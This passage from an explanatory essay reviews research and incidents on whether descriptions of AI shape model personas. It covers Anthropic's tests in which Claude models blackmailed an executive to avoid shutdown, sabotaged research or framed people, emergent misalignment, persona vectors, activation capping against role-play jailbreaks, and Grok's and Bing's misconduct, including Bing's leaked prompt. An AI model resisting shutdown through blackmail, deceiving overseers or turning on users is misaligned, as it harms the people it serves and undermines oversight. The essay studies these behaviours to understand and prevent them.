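0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.31 = 0.35.

Such a model would pick the first option 60 per cent of the time overall, which is at the edge of the range Tice and colleagues report for most of their prompts. Position could therefore explain about 4 points of the 14-point gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, but probably not most of it.

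The filter removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as unfavourable text, so the comparison shows the effect of text about AI in general, not of stories about evil machines specifically. To measure the effect of those stories, researchers would need a model trained on data with only those stories removed.

The held-out questions are better evidence than the questions with matching documents, because those documents nearly give the answers. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on similar subjects, so a model could do well on the held-out set by learning only that an AI in such a question defers to its developers. The descriptions would still have changed the model's behaviour, but more narrowly than if it had acquired a new character.

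Personality tests also gave only limited evidence of the broad change that the persona theory predicts. The good examples made little difference to scores on the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. They lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy before post-training, but post-training removed most of the differences between the models.

As a check on the test, the researchers trained models on harmful advice, which is known to produce broad misconduct. These models also chose more misaligned actions on the test questions, so the answers have some connection with how a model behaves elsewhere. But choosing a multiple-choice answer is very different from deceiving a developer over several hours of work, and these models are too small to act as capable agents.

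For comparison, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B are ordinary open models of similar size, trained without any of these documents. With the same prompt, OLMo 2 chose the misaligned action 8 per cent of the time and OLMo 3 13 per cent. Tice and colleagues borrowed most of OLMo 3's post-training but left out its final stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. The OLMo models also had different pretraining, so we can't tell which difference matters. But good examples are evidently not the only way to reach a rate of about 9 per cent.

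Post-training reversed some of the gains. With no system prompt, the rate rose from 9 to 13 per cent in the model that had good examples throughout, and from 1 to 15 per cent in the one that had them at the end. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the safety data in post-training, which dealt mainly with harmful requests from users, and their own documents, which dealt with deception and power-seeking by AI.

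### Blackmail in Anthropic's tests

In 2025 Anthropic published tests of much larger models. In one, the model manages email at a fictional company and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96 per cent of trials, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score.

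In May 2026 Anthropic attributed the behaviour primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Some headlines went further, including The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

In *Teaching Claude Why*, a more careful technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes of the blackmail behavior. Anthropic's training in good conduct might have rewarded the wrong thing, training for other skills might have had a harmful side effect, or safety training might not have prepared the model for situations like this, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the third is largely responsible. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted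 of ordinary chats without tools, whereas the blackmail test puts the model in the position of an agent.

In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 has an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that some of the safety training was tied to the character called Claude, and that the model predicted worse behavior from AI characters in general. However, the rate was still quite high under the name Claude.

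Anthropic also ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model. The rate of misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. If this training had been encouraging blackmail, the rate should have risen.

In the experiment closest to Turner's hypothesis, Kutasov and colleagues trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that behaves in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. The stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations, yet they significantly reduced misconduct in the tests. A larger collection that combined stories with other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The models in these experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have recognised it from that report.

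Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction. They rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kind AI, such as a cheerful and steadfast AI companion for Huckleberry Finn, but these stories had far less effect than documents that described an AI's choices directly. Tice and colleagues suggest that too much of the stories' text is plot and scenery, or that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't apply a lesson from an everyday adventure to a high-stakes decision. Anthropic's stories also narrated the character's reasons and feelings, and its models were more capable. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

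### Training that gives reasons

Anthropic got larger improvements from training on example conversations than from training on stories. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged over three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. This reduced how often the model gave in, but only to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when they used new transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much of this data.

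A different dataset worked just as well with 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the largest set of temptations. In it, the user faces the dilemma, such as whether to get around some form of oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives advice. Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19 per cent, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the replies rather than their subject.

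This result matters to anyone trying to fix the behaviour, but it provides little evidence about the cause. Conversations about users' dilemmas describe what AI is like only in so far as each reply shows the assistant's character. On the persona selection model, training on them would work by making a principled assistant more likely, but it may also simply teach the model how to reason about such cases.

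The perfect scores of later Claude versions also need careful interpretation. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on situations modelled on the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on test-like situations. Opus 4.5's score is therefore better evidence that the new training generalises.

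The gains also lasted through reinforcement learning on a smaller model, where the versions that started out better behaved remained better behaved than the others. As in the experiments by Tice and colleagues, what a model had learned from documents still affected its behavior after further training.

### Did the stories cause the blackmail?

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, mainly objects that good stories could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it. The post accepts that models pick up behaviour from pretraining, but argues that Anthropic's claim is much more specific. The company blamed text about evil AI, and its experiments don't separate the effect of such text from that of everything else in the pretraining data.

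The post gives two other explanations that fit the results. Claude may have learned from the many stories in which one human blackmails another, and cast itself as a disgruntled employee. The scenario encourages this because it includes a secret, a threat and a deadline, details that a thriller's plot would normally use. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have given the model a weak tendency to seek power. In either case, training on many stories about a virtuous AI could have outweighed the original cause.

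Other forum members replied that the stories do count as evidence, because they show that expectations from pretraining affect a model's behaviour even after later training. That makes Anthropic's explanation plausible, but it supports the disgruntled employee explanation equally well, since that would come from pretraining too.

Anthropic's evidence against a cause in post-training is also incomplete. The reduced version of post-training concentrated on safety data, and the later reinforcement learning used tasks chosen to discourage harm. Neither experiment repeats the training in coding and other skills, so neither rules out a harmful side effect of that training. The name-swapping test supports a cause outside the Claude character, but it doesn't show that the cause was fiction about AI.

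Researchers could settle the question by training one model without stories about evil AI, another without stories about human blackmail, and a third on the full mixture, then giving all three the same post-training and the blackmail test. Doing this with a model as capable as Claude would be very expensive. Kutasov and colleagues don't report such an experiment and say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. I think that is a reasonable guess, but the company's public statement made it sound like a finding.

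Another objection in the LessWrong post is that a very capable future AI wouldn't need a story to discover that staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal. If so, better stories might improve today's models without solving the problem in more powerful ones. These experiments can't test that. The post also criticizes the theory for shifting blame from AI companies to novelists and critics, although the companies choose what to train on. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't affect whether the theory is true.

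Some people have concluded that writers should stop publishing warnings about AI. This demand followed AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, and the group responded in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Transformer reports the group's argument that if bad stories can make a model bad, a developer can supply a million good ones. Results from Tice and colleagues partly support this argument. Good examples cut misaligned choices to 9 per cent even though the training data still contained all the ordinary text about dangerous AI.

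Leaving discussion of harmful AI behaviour out of the training data could also leave a model worse prepared. Good examples often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, and writing them requires someone to think about the harm. Developers may still want to remove some material. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in Transformer for filtering out discussions of security measures, so that a misaligned model would have to work out for itself how to evade them. This reason for withholding information would apply even if stories had no effect on a model's character.

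### When later training introduces bad behaviour

Pretraining on good examples of AI behaviour didn't protect models against later harmful training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models, training them further on small, specialised datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one pretrained on good examples. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it also appeared in the models that learned to write insecure code. By contrast, harmless training in programming and multiple-choice questions left the differences between the four models largely intact.

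*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial language to study how pretraining affects this kind of spread. Each input is a sequence of steps, and each task has two acceptable answers. In one task, for example, the model can give either the last step or the first. The researchers label one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", but neither is harmful.

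They pretrained a very small model on both aligned and misaligned answers, then trained it to give the aligned answer everywhere. Next, they fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer to one task in one domain (roughly, a subject area) and measured how far the misaligned answers had spread to other domains.

For the easiest task, the mixture in pretraining made almost no difference. The spread was between 15 and 18 per cent whether misaligned answers made up 32.5 per cent of the pretraining data or all of it. For the hardest task, the spread roughly doubled from 7 to 15 per cent over the same range. The researchers suggest that a model's earlier exposure matters most for tasks it hasn't learned well.

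If the same were true of real language, removing some of the bad examples of an easy behaviour might do little to contain it once fine-tuning had brought it out. But unlike stories about AI, the experiment's data contains no characters or descriptions of the model. Even its lowest share of misaligned data is more than thirty times the 1 per cent of synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues added. The experiment also measures how bad behaviour spreads after someone has trained it in, not whether pretraining alone produces it.

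### Models whose self-descriptions don't match their behaviour

If harmful fine-tuning gives a model a malicious character, the model might also describe itself as malicious. An earlier study found that misaligned models do rate themselves as more harmful. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this prediction with six harmful datasets and one model, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct.

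The researchers asked each fine-tuned model 350 questions, ten times each, and had another model judge whether the answers were harmful. They also showed each fine-tuned model descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and asked which it resembled more.

| Fine-tuning data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten (%) | Chose the misaligned description (%) |
|---|---|---|
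| Risky financial, bad medical and extreme sports advice | 87–93 | 96–100 |
| Insecure code | 65 | 0 |
| Bad security advice | 97 | 0 |
| Bad legal advice | 92 | 0 |

The models in the first row behaved badly and described themselves as bad. The other three also behaved badly but always identified with the aligned system. The researchers found a similar pattern when they showed a model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99 per cent of the time when that answer was very harmful. The model trained on insecure code picked its own answer only 14 per cent of the time when that answer was very harmful, but 97 per cent of the time when it was harmless.

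This counts against the idea that every kind of harmful fine-tuning brings out the same malicious character. It doesn't refute the persona selection model, because a malicious character might well lie about itself. But if the theory allows for both honest and dishonest villains, it needs to predict which one a given dataset will produce. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that some datasets change a model's behaviour without much changing its descriptions of itself. Their preliminary measurements of the models' internal activity are consistent with this.

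The split may also reflect how the datasets were made. All three in the first row came from one earlier study and the other three came from elsewhere, so differences in style or severity could matter as much as the subject. The three models that identified with the aligned system still rated themselves as more misaligned than the original model did, at 0.28 to 0.41 compared with 0.04 on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned). A monitor that checked for any change would have detected this, but one that asked the model to choose between two descriptions would have passed all three.

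Anthropic found a milder gap between knowing a description and adopting it. After training a model on documents about the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues asked it both what Claude thinks and what the model itself thinks. The answers differed, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can evidently learn what people say about Claude without applying all of it to itself. The documents did have practical effects, since models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less.

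Further training on descriptions can also change behavior that the descriptions don't mention. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models that already gave harmful advice on 600 examples in which an assistant says it is conscious. The models then gave fewer harmful answers. Examples in which the assistant denies being conscious reduced harmful answers by a similar amount, so the claim of consciousness probably didn't cause the reduction. The researchers suggest that both sets reinforce the model's identity as an AI assistant and so strengthen its original character. A third set, in which the assistant claims to be self-aware, didn't have the same effect, which makes that explanation less certain.

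## Measurements of personas inside the model

A model's answers aren't enough to tell whether a description has changed its character or only given it something to imitate. The models trained on insecure code, for instance, gave harmful answers but still identified with a well-behaved assistant. Researchers who can read a model's internal numbers can also look for a quantity that changes when the model receives a description, then alter that quantity and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

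### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Each layer adds its results to the list from the layer before, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

If the list had only two numbers, we could plot each activation as a point on a sheet of paper. A direction would be an arrow on that sheet, such as "4 to the right and 3 up". Real activations need thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a model's activations average (5, 2) over hostile replies and (1, −1) over friendly ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives the arrow (4, 3), which has length 5. The projection of a new activation, (2, 1), measures how far along the arrow it lies:

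(2 × 4 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 2.2.

The friendly average has a projection of 0.2 and the hostile average 5.2, so the new activation lies two fifths of the way from friendly to hostile.

Researchers can also steer the model by adding the direction to its activations while it writes. If its replies then become hostile, the direction affects behaviour. However, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that some directions that accurately identified sycophantic answers did little to change them when used for steering.

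### Making a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues turned this subtraction into a standard procedure in 2025 and called the result a persona vector. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the recipe. Researchers write five pairs of system prompts, in which one prompt brings out a trait and the other suppresses it. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt, which makes 200 replies. The researchers average the activations over each set of replies and subtract:

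persona vector = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) gives an example of two opposing prompts for empathy. One tells the model to respond with deep understanding, and the other tells it to be detached and dismiss the person's feelings as irrelevant. Under each prompt, the model has to say how it would support a friend who has just lost a job. A second model rates the replies, and the researchers discard those that don't show the intended behaviour. Both sets of replies answer the same questions, so the subject matter should largely cancel out, but differences in tone will remain because a warm reply also sounds different from a cold one.

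A model fresh from pretraining doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, described a character called Alex in the third person and had the model continue his story. They could extract working persona vectors after about 0.22 per cent of the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant, although the earliest ones pointed in a noticeably different direction from the final ones. This fits the persona selection model's claim that the characters come from pretraining. A direction taken from text about somebody else can therefore change the assistant's own conduct when researchers add it by hand, but this doesn't show whether the assistant would change just from reading about Alex.

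### Reading the vector before the answer

If a description works by shifting the model's activations along a persona vector, the shift should be measurable before the model writes anything. Karny and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. They had Claude Haiku write 25 system prompts for each trait, calling for the trait at levels from 1 to 5. They then projected the activation at the last token of each prompt onto the trait's vector.

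The requested level explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in the projection for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, 56 to 57 per cent for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34 per cent for hallucination. So a written description moves the internal measure roughly in line with the requested level. However, Karny and colleagues compared the projection with the requested level, not with the chatbot's later behaviour. They also chose the layer that gave the best fit on these same prompts, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. Shorter prompts produced larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, which is another reason to compare descriptions of equal length.

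Not every trait has a usable vector. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits on Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly, steerable if adding the vector brought it out, and intractable if neither was true. The steerable traits included sycophancy, hallucination and sarcasm. For "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed to make a vector. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the model still worked on the original, so the original had a direction for evil even though its refusals blocked the usual way of finding it.

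All nine traits related to agents' work, such as being resourceful, goal-oriented or ethical, were natural in both models. Zeng and colleagues only tried to strengthen these traits, which could have little effect. An attacker would want to weaken an agent's ethics, and this experiment provides no evidence of how easily that can be done.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* maps the characters a model could play, using three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The map locates the assistant among these characters, which a vector for one trait can't do. The researchers listed 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to oracle and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts for every role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the suitable answers to get that role's vector.

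They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the roles. The leading direction was much the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation of the other roles.

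To see what moves a model along this axis, the researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing help kept the model near its default. Conversations with emotionally distressed users, and philosophical ones about the nature of AI, moved it far from that default. In one case study, Qwen drifted while a user talked about the model's supposed awakening, and it eventually called the user, whose family was worried, "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

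The content of the latest user message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A model that has drifted can therefore return quickly. In another case, a user cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, and ordinary requests for explanations gradually returned it to the assistant's range. It had complied with earlier harmful requests, but after this return it refused one in half of the reruns. An agent that reads a hostile description of itself and then goes back to comparing prices might recover in the same way, but these conversations contained no retrieved text.

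Coding sessions may also be less safe than 15-turn conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed long agentic coding sessions and found that many of the 23 models drifted, mainly in their tone and how they spoke about themselves. Summarising the earlier context didn't reliably reset them. The study measured what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether they had moved along the Assistant Axis.

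Distance from the default assistant persona also predicts harmful answers only roughly. Across 2,750 opening exchanges, models further from that persona were more likely to answer a harmful question next, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, and only the demon gave many harmful answers.

### Limiting the movement

The researchers also tried holding the model near its default, with a method they call activation capping. If p is an activation's projection on the axis, v is an arrow of length 1 along it and τ is a chosen minimum, then

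new activation = old activation + max(τ − p, 0) × v.

The intervention changes an activation only when it is below a set minimum. If the minimum is 3, an activation of 1 rises to 3, and an activation of 4 stays the same.

The researchers tested capping on prompts that tell a model to play someone who would help with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models, compared with at most 4.5 per cent for the same requests without a role. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. At those starting rates, about a quarter to a third of the attempts would still succeed after a cut of that size. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum based on results from these same tests, so capping might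 do a little worse on new ones.

An effect on the axis doesn't by itself prove that the axis is the cause. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that adding any direction that overlaps with such an axis will push the model along it. The paper therefore measures how far random features move a model for a given amount of overlap, and looks for movement beyond that baseline.

### Three attention heads

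Izawa and colleagues looked for where a persona enters the running total. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the persona direction changed abruptly at one layer and then stayed nearly constant. The same three heads in that layer contributed most of the change for all six personas tested, including "evil", "humorous" and "passionate".

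The researchers then gave Qwen prompts that called for a persona and switched off these heads, then similar ones in two other layers. The persona largely disappeared from the replies. Switching off random heads had no such effect, and the replies stayed coherent. This experiment is close to the suppression test proposed earlier for the persona theory. Together with the projections in *Neural Transparency*, it is good evidence that a description in the prompt changes an internal variable, and that this variable affects what the model does.

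This finding is weaker evidence for a character, because the same heads serve evil, humour and passion and may control manner of speaking in general. Izawa and colleagues call them "Style Modulation Heads". Strengthening harmful personas through these heads sometimes damaged knowledge and instruction following more than steering the whole residual stream, which the researchers take as a sign that harmful replies involve more than style. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers.

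### OpenAI's persona features

Researchers can extract a persona vector only for a trait they have already named. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a method without this limit. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learned to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a dictionary of 2.1 million directions, called features. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code, which made it broadly malicious, and looked for the features that had become more active.

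The researchers steered the original GPT-4o with the 1,000 most promising features and kept the ten that best controlled its misconduct. The strongest feature, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text and on prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards by giving it a persona. Adding it made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the corrupted models behave better.

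The feature also became more active before misconduct appeared. When 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, it was already clearly more active, although the model still scored zero on the misconduct test. Misconduct appeared only when bad examples reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

The researchers chose these features after seeing which models had gone wrong, so the features might reflect the change in those models without having existed beforehand to cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting its persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning. It reports that intervening on these directions changes the misconduct, using matched random directions as the control.

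Both results could arise without a single villainous persona inside the model. Six of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found concern sarcasm or something close to it, such as scathing reviews. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuning dataset led to a different mix of misconduct, and no mix matched any single feature. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that most of the features that changed the most had no evident connection to alignment. Among those that did, features for manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal and the assistant's identity fell. This looks more like a shift among many loosely related habits than one character replacing another.

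GPT-4o is also an exception because it is a closed model. Most of the other internal measurements come from open models, since outsiders can't read a closed model's activations. The models in *The Assistant Axis* either had no training in extended reasoning or ran with it turned off, so an agent that reasons at length before buying something may not have the same axis.

### Steering as a defence

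A developer who can measure a trait may want to subtract it. Developers usually check that the model still does well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and it usually does. But MMLU evidently doesn't detect a loss of coherence in the model's writing. In the experiments by Izawa and colleagues, MMLU scores fell by no more than half a per cent for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the writing incoherent. Steering only the three heads preserved coherence better in 20 of 24 comparisons.

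Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, examined a method in which developers add the vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning a model on data that would teach it that trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training should build less of it into the parameters. The developers remove the vector after training. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the strength of the vector increased. The table shows results, in percentages, for models fine-tuned on made-up facts.

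| Model | Hallucination remaining, strongest steering | Harmful requests answered, no steering | Harmful requests answered, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

The method barely reduced hallucination in Llama, and its main effect in all three models was to make them less willing to answer harmful requests. This side effect was welcome, and may largely have undone damage from the fine-tuning. For sycophancy, the changes in compliance with harmful requests were small and depended on the safety test. In Llama, compliance rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent on one test and fell on another. Tang and colleagues ran each condition once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

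*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports a side effect that is more worrying for an agent that reads strangers' pages. Steering models to rely on the text they are given helped when that text contained correct, updated information, but it also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant passages.

### A boast may leave no trace

These methods could show whether a description on a web page affects an agent's persona. A researcher would let the agent retrieve an article that calls it resentful, then measure the projection of its activations onto a hostility vector during its next, unrelated step. The control would be the same article about another company's product, as in the behavioural test suggested earlier. The experiments described here did not test this, because they put the descriptions in system prompts or users' messages.

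A payroll vendor's boast differs because it describes the product. It can change which vendor looks best to the agent without changing how polite, careful or businesslike the agent is. There is no reason to expect it to shift the model's activations along a vector for evil or sycophancy, and a monitor that tracked only those vectors would report nothing unusual. A researcher could build a vector for promotional language by comparing boastful pages with neutral ones, but it would flag honest companies too, as a text filter would. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) also warns that such monitors become unreliable on text unlike the examples used to build them.

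Capping wouldn't help either. It acts only when a model moves away from the end of the axis where the evaluator, reviewer and consultant personas are, and an agent comparing payroll software is already at that end.

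## Cases from deployed systems

Cases from deployed systems can show that a behavior occurs outside the laboratory, but they rarely show why, because nobody ran the same system on the same day without the text suspected of causing it. Companies often change several things at once when a product embarrasses them, and outsiders usually have only screenshots and the company's own explanation. Counting cases doesn't help much either, because the news doesn't cover chatbots that read insulting articles about themselves and carry on as normal.

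Grok is the most frequently cited example of persona hyperstition. It went wrong twice within a week in July 2025, for a different reason each time.

### Grok's posts of 8 July 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers users who tag it in threads on the social network X. In May 2025 it kept bringing up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, then published the prompt.

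Outsiders could therefore see xAI edit the prompt in early July. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI also added a line that allowed politically incorrect claims, and it removed that line on Tuesday 8 July. That day Grok praised Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a robotic Hitler in a 1992 video game.

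xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, not the weekend edits that had looked like the obvious cause. According to its account, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update restored a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and they stayed in use for 16 hours. xAI says it ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see whether the fault disappeared, and traced the behaviour to three lines. The first described Grok as blunt and unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI believes these lines led Grok to put engagement above its values and to build on any hate speech already in the thread.

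If this is right, the prompt on GitHub was only part of what Grok received, and people who used it to explain the posts were working with incomplete text. xAI also doesn't seem to have thought that permission to be politically incorrect was the problem. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that on 15 July the company returned to an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

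xAI's ablations are the nearest thing to a controlled experiment in this case. However, the company gave no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. It also says that it removed the old code and rebuilt the whole system, so the end of the trouble doesn't show which change ended it.

Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said that Grok had been too compliant with users, and PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* quotes him blaming "a system prompt regression". Both remarks fit the company's account. But Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces a 12 July post in which he complained that system prompts could not fix Grok's politics because of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". xAI said in its apology, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology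 For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), that the cause was independent of the underlying model. Both may be partly right, since an instruction to match the tone of a thread can only bring out what the model has learned to write.

On xAI's account, a persona description contributed, because the line about not being afraid to offend describes a character, but xAI itself put that line in the system prompt. xAI says the strangers' posts influenced Grok through their tone, and doesn't mention posts about Grok's reputation. In a comparable case, Michigan Public reports that Twitter users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler within 24 hours of its release in 2016, when it had hardly any reputation that could have influenced it.

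A feedback loop could still have started during the day. After Grok used the name "MechaHitler", users repeated it in their posts, and a bot that follows the tone of a thread would have read those posts before replying. Such a loop would justify Franklin and colleagues' claim that persona hyperstition was "arguably" at work, but neither they nor xAI compare threads containing the name with similar threads without it.

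Grok's behaviour after it returned to X counts against a strong version of the self-fulfilling persona idea. By then, far more text linked it to "MechaHitler" than before, and some users were calling for the character to come back. In replies quoted by Engadget, Grok dismissed the episode as a bug. The old instructions were gone, and the bad reputation alone didn't bring the behaviour back in those exchanges, although xAI may have prepared Grok for the question.

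### The surname

The second event involved a different model, Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July. Within days, users of Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, asked it for its surname and no other text. It answered "Hitler". TechIssuesToday (2025) quotes a 13 July post by a user, Simon Smith, who said people had repeatedly replicated the answer. He attributed it to the "MechaHitler" incident and to hyperstition, eight months before Google DeepMind's taxonomy appeared.

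xAI gave its explanation on 15 July in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models. Grok had no surname, so it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about having called itself "MechaHitler". xAI reported a related fault at the same time. When someone asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what Musk or xAI had said so that it could agree with them. Willison had noticed these searches earlier, and suggested that Grok might have "a weird sense of identity".

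This event fits persona hyperstition much better than the posts of 8 July do. It is almost identical to the RoboStalin example in the taxonomy. Grok produced the name, people spread it, and a search returned it to a newer model, whose answer seemed to confirm it. The loop took about five days and needed no retraining. The evidence is weakest for the search, because xAI published no logs and outsiders cannot check its account.

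But the loop changed only one answer, and these accounts don't report the wider change that the persona theory predicts, such as Grok 4 Heavy treating users worse after finding the meme. An ordinary retrieval error would explain the surname just as well. Grok looked up a fact that didn't exist and repeated the closest match, as it might have done for a stranger's middle name. It was also told to reply with only a surname, so it had no room to add that the name came from a joke.

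### What xAI told Grok about its identity

xAI responded with a new passage in the system prompt, which Willison reproduces. For questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, it told the model not to trust third-party sources on the web or X. Grok was to "represent the identity you already know, not an externally-defined one", and to avoid searching in these cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because users could still get the old answer by requesting a search. Another new line told Grok to base its opinions on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". That line matters for the loop as well, since the meme began with something a past Grok had written.

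In the worked loop from the theory section, this fix lowers the number for how strongly descriptions affect behaviour. A company can apply it in an afternoon, but it covers only questions about Grok. The instruction doesn't clearly apply if the model comes across a hostile description of itself while comparing payroll vendors.

It also leaves open the slower route, through training data. The identity that Grok "already knows" comes partly from that data, and a later model may train on thousands of articles about July 2025. Outsiders are also sometimes right about a model. Blandfort and Pawar found that models are poor at predicting their own behaviour, so a journalist who has tested Grok may describe it better than Grok can. A user who asks whether Grok has ever posted antisemitic remarks should get an answer based on the news reports. xAI published no figures on how the new lines changed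 either kind of answer.

### Bing's "Sydney"

Microsoft's Bing chatbot retrieved coverage of itself two years before Grok did. Microsoft opened it to testers in February 2023, with live web search. Users soon tricked it into revealing its instructions, including its internal code name, Sydney, and published them. One of these users, a student named Marvin von Hagen, then asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It found his posts about the leak and called him a threat to its security and privacy. When other users showed it news reports about the leak, it disputed the reports and attacked the people behind them.

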